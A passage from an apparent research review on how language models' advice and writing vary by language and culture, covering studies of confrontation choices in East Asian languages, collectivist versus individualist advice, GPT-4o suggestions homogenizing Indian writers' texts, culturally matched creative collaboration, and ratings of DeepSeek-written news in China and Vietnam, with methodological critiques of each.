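|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
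| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 37.0 |

The first column shows whether translation changed the problems. If a question had become milder in Korean, it would probably have stayed milder when translated back, but the back-translated questions led to about as much confrontation as the originals. Asking in an East Asian language lowered confrontation by 8 points even when the models had to answer in English, and telling them to answer in that language lowered it by only 2 more. The models answered with a single English label, so politeness conventions in writing could hardly affect the answer. They could still affect it through the question, because Japanese and Korean sentences express a level of politeness that is lost in English.

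All eight models chose confrontation less often when asked in the other languages than when asked the back-translated questions, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 38% to 19%, while the rate for one version of Google's Gemma 4 hardly changed. Averaged over the models and the 12 languages, the drop was largest for family questions (33% to 24%) and smallest for work questions (28% to 24%).

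The written advice fits the theory of the two selves less well. If the models had picked up an interdependent outlook, their advice in East Asian languages should have been more considerate of other people's feelings. GPT-4o, which scored the advice, rated it 0.46 standard deviations less considerate than the English advice. The models had translated these answers into English before the scoring, which may have removed some of the tact. When they answered East Asian questions directly in English, the difference was only 0.16. Either way, the models' less confrontational choices did not come with more considerate wording.

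Giving a model a persona had a different effect from having it answer in another language. When asked about a boyfriend who responds to every complaint with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 answered in Korean by choosing redirection and suggested telling him that the feedback was not an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it chose confrontation and suggested telling him to stop defending himself. Personas also changed the models' choices less than language did on average, whereas in the value surveys naming a country usually helped more than changing the language. "Native Korean speaker" may be a weaker hint than a nationality because it does not specify where the person lives.

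The lower rate of confrontation in East Asian languages is consistent with the human evidence on avoiding conflict. But Won and Hu collected no answers from people, so it is unclear whether the 11-point gap with English reproduces or exaggerates a human one. Their definition of confrontation also includes going to an authority figure, which a deferential employee might prefer to challenging a colleague directly.

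Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to measure deference to family more directly. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child's wish to work abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). These are the average scores for five of the countries:

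| Country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The same dilemmas in English with no country named scored 4.23, so language alone changed the advice little, except in Hindi. Adding "I am from China" or "I am from Japan" changed it more. Each score averages only 30 answers. Among prompts that named the country, those in the local language drew slightly more collectivist advice from Claude and slightly more individualist advice from Gemini than those in English.

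Jeripity Venkata's main conclusion, that the models are more individualist than people in most of these countries, is unsound because the survey questions used for comparison measure other things. The question used for attitudes to divorce is about greater respect for authority (World Values Survey, 2024, United States data), and the one used for deference to authority is about confidence in the government (World Values Survey). The question used for women's roles is about confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023, German data), and the one used for obedience is about whether men make better business executives than women (World Values Survey). The finding that the models portray Japanese people as too collectivist is unsound for the same reason.

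The separate scores for family and deference are also hard to use. The scoring instructions defined 1 only as collectivist and 5 only as individualist, so a low family score could mean that the advice put family first or that it ignored family. There still appears to be no sound study of deference to family in advice across languages.

### Indians and Americans writing with suggestions

People who write with a model might keep their own style by rejecting its suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received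 suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The rest wrote without suggestions. GPT-4o received no instructions about culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

To compare the texts, Agarwal and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

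similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and identical lists have a similarity of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did (*d* = 0.44).

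This increase does not show which group changed, so the researchers also compared each group's texts written with suggestions to the other group's unaided texts. Indians' texts were closer to Americans' unaided texts when written with suggestions than without (*d* = 0.22). Americans' texts written with suggestions were also closer to Indians' unaided texts, but the change was smaller (*d* = 0.12).

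Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards Western styles. Part of the difference may arise because the Indians accepted more help, with suggestions supplying 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'. Texts also became more alike within each country, so the suggestions drew everyone towards common wording. The researchers do not report testing whether 0.22 is reliably larger than 0.12. Their main similarity test also overstates its certainty because it treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

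In a second analysis, which does not depend on these pairs, a program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the unaided texts and 83.5% of the texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The email task did not ask about food, festivals or public figures, so the suggestions probably changed the style as well as the choice of topics. The reasons people gave for needing leave could also reveal their country, though. Correcting Indians' grammar does not explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups. Nobody coded the emails for deference or directness, so it is unclear whether the suggestions removed differences in how people address a superior or only differences in phrasing.

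Essays on the Hindu festival of Diwali written without suggestions described details such as worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Thirteen of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 who had suggestions, but this difference is too small to be reliable.

A model's effect on writing may depend on when it contributes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English writers invented metaphors. The metaphors became less varied in both groups when a model supplied ideas, but largely kept their variety when it only polished the writers' own. Autocomplete suggestions come before the writer has finished a thought, so they can supply the idea as well as the wording.

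### Creative work with American and Chinese models

If a culturally distant model pulls writers away from their own style, a model from their own culture might serve them better. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *AI models as cultural beings*. They first gave multiple-choice psychological scales to ChatGPT (3.5 and 4) and Baidu's ErnieBot (3.5 and 4), and report that the American and Chinese models largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of the cultures their training data came from.

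Hu and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 with tasks on emotion and thinking style, but not values, and found no such consistent pattern. For example, ERNIE was more likely than GPT-4o to treat a big smile as ideal (average 0.78 against 0.60), although Americans usually prefer bigger smiles than Chinese people do.

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people worked with a model on creative problems. When the person's cultural background matched the model's, the solutions were more useful but no more novel. The benefit appeared for local problems but not global ones. Tan and colleagues attribute it to flow, or absorption in a task. They report the same results in a field study that used reports from supervisors and their subordinates.

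Shared values could explain the benefit, but so could local knowledge. A Chinese model may suggest a suitable shop, holiday or regulation because its training text mentions more of them, regardless of the view of the self it has learned. This would also explain why a match did not help with global problems. People may become absorbed because the suggestions are good, so flow could be a result of useful ideas as well as a cause.

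Judgements of usefulness also depend on who makes them. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* reports that Chinese and Western readers each rated stories by authors from their own culture as more appropriate, but both groups found the Chinese authors' stories more original. If shared culture affects what people consider appropriate, local judges may give higher scores to solutions from a matched pair even when those solutions don't work better in practice.

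Agarwal and colleagues' results also suggest that a mismatch makes the model less helpful. Indians edited at least one suggestion in 64% of their texts, compared with 59% for Americans, and gained less writing speed from each suggestion they accepted. But Indians also accepted more suggestions, which could explain the smaller gain if each additional one saved less time.

### News in China and Vietnam

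Yang, Deng and Cheng (2026), in *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, studied readers' judgements rather than the writing process. They took four articles from the Chinese outlet *Beijing News* and four from the Vietnamese outlet *VnExpress*, gave DeepSeek the basic facts of each, and had it write a new article of roughly the same length. Journalism and communication students, 74 in China and 66 in Vietnam, read their own country's articles without knowing who or what had written them. They rated seven qualities, such as readability and balanced use of sources, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

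| Topic | Human-written, China | Human-written, Vietnam | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 4.48 | 5.13 | 5.14 | 5.44 |
| Health | 5.10 | 5.32 | 5.04 | 5.29 |
| Society | 4.88 | 5.24 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Finance | 4.93 | 5.29 | 5.22 | 5.19 |
| Average | 4.85 | 5.25 | 5.18 | 5.33 |

The gap between the countries shrank from 0.40 points for human-written news to 0.15 for DeepSeek's, but it did not shrink for health news. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the change, because it would have raised the Vietnamese ratings of both kinds of article.

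These ratings measure what students thought of the articles, not whether the articles expressed Chinese or Vietnamese values. The two groups also read about different events, so the larger gap for human-written news may exist only because the four Vietnamese articles were better than the four Chinese ones. In both countries, DeepSeek's articles had a more varied vocabulary than the journalists' articles, which doesn't support the idea that ratings converged because DeepSeek's writing was more uniform.

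Yang and colleagues suggest that Chinese students may have preferred DeepSeek's articles because people with an interdependent self endorse technology that their country promotes. They present this as speculation, since they did not measure self-construal. The explanation also fits poorly with the study's design, because the students did not know which articles DeepSeek had written.

To find cultural content, researchers would have to compare the articles themselves. The *VnExpress* headline about a rare hornbill said the bird had wandered into a house, while DeepSeek's said residents and authorities had cooperated to rescue it. Two headlines could easily differ by chance. A proper test would have models and journalists write many articles from the same facts in several languages, and count how often each credits a group or an individual.
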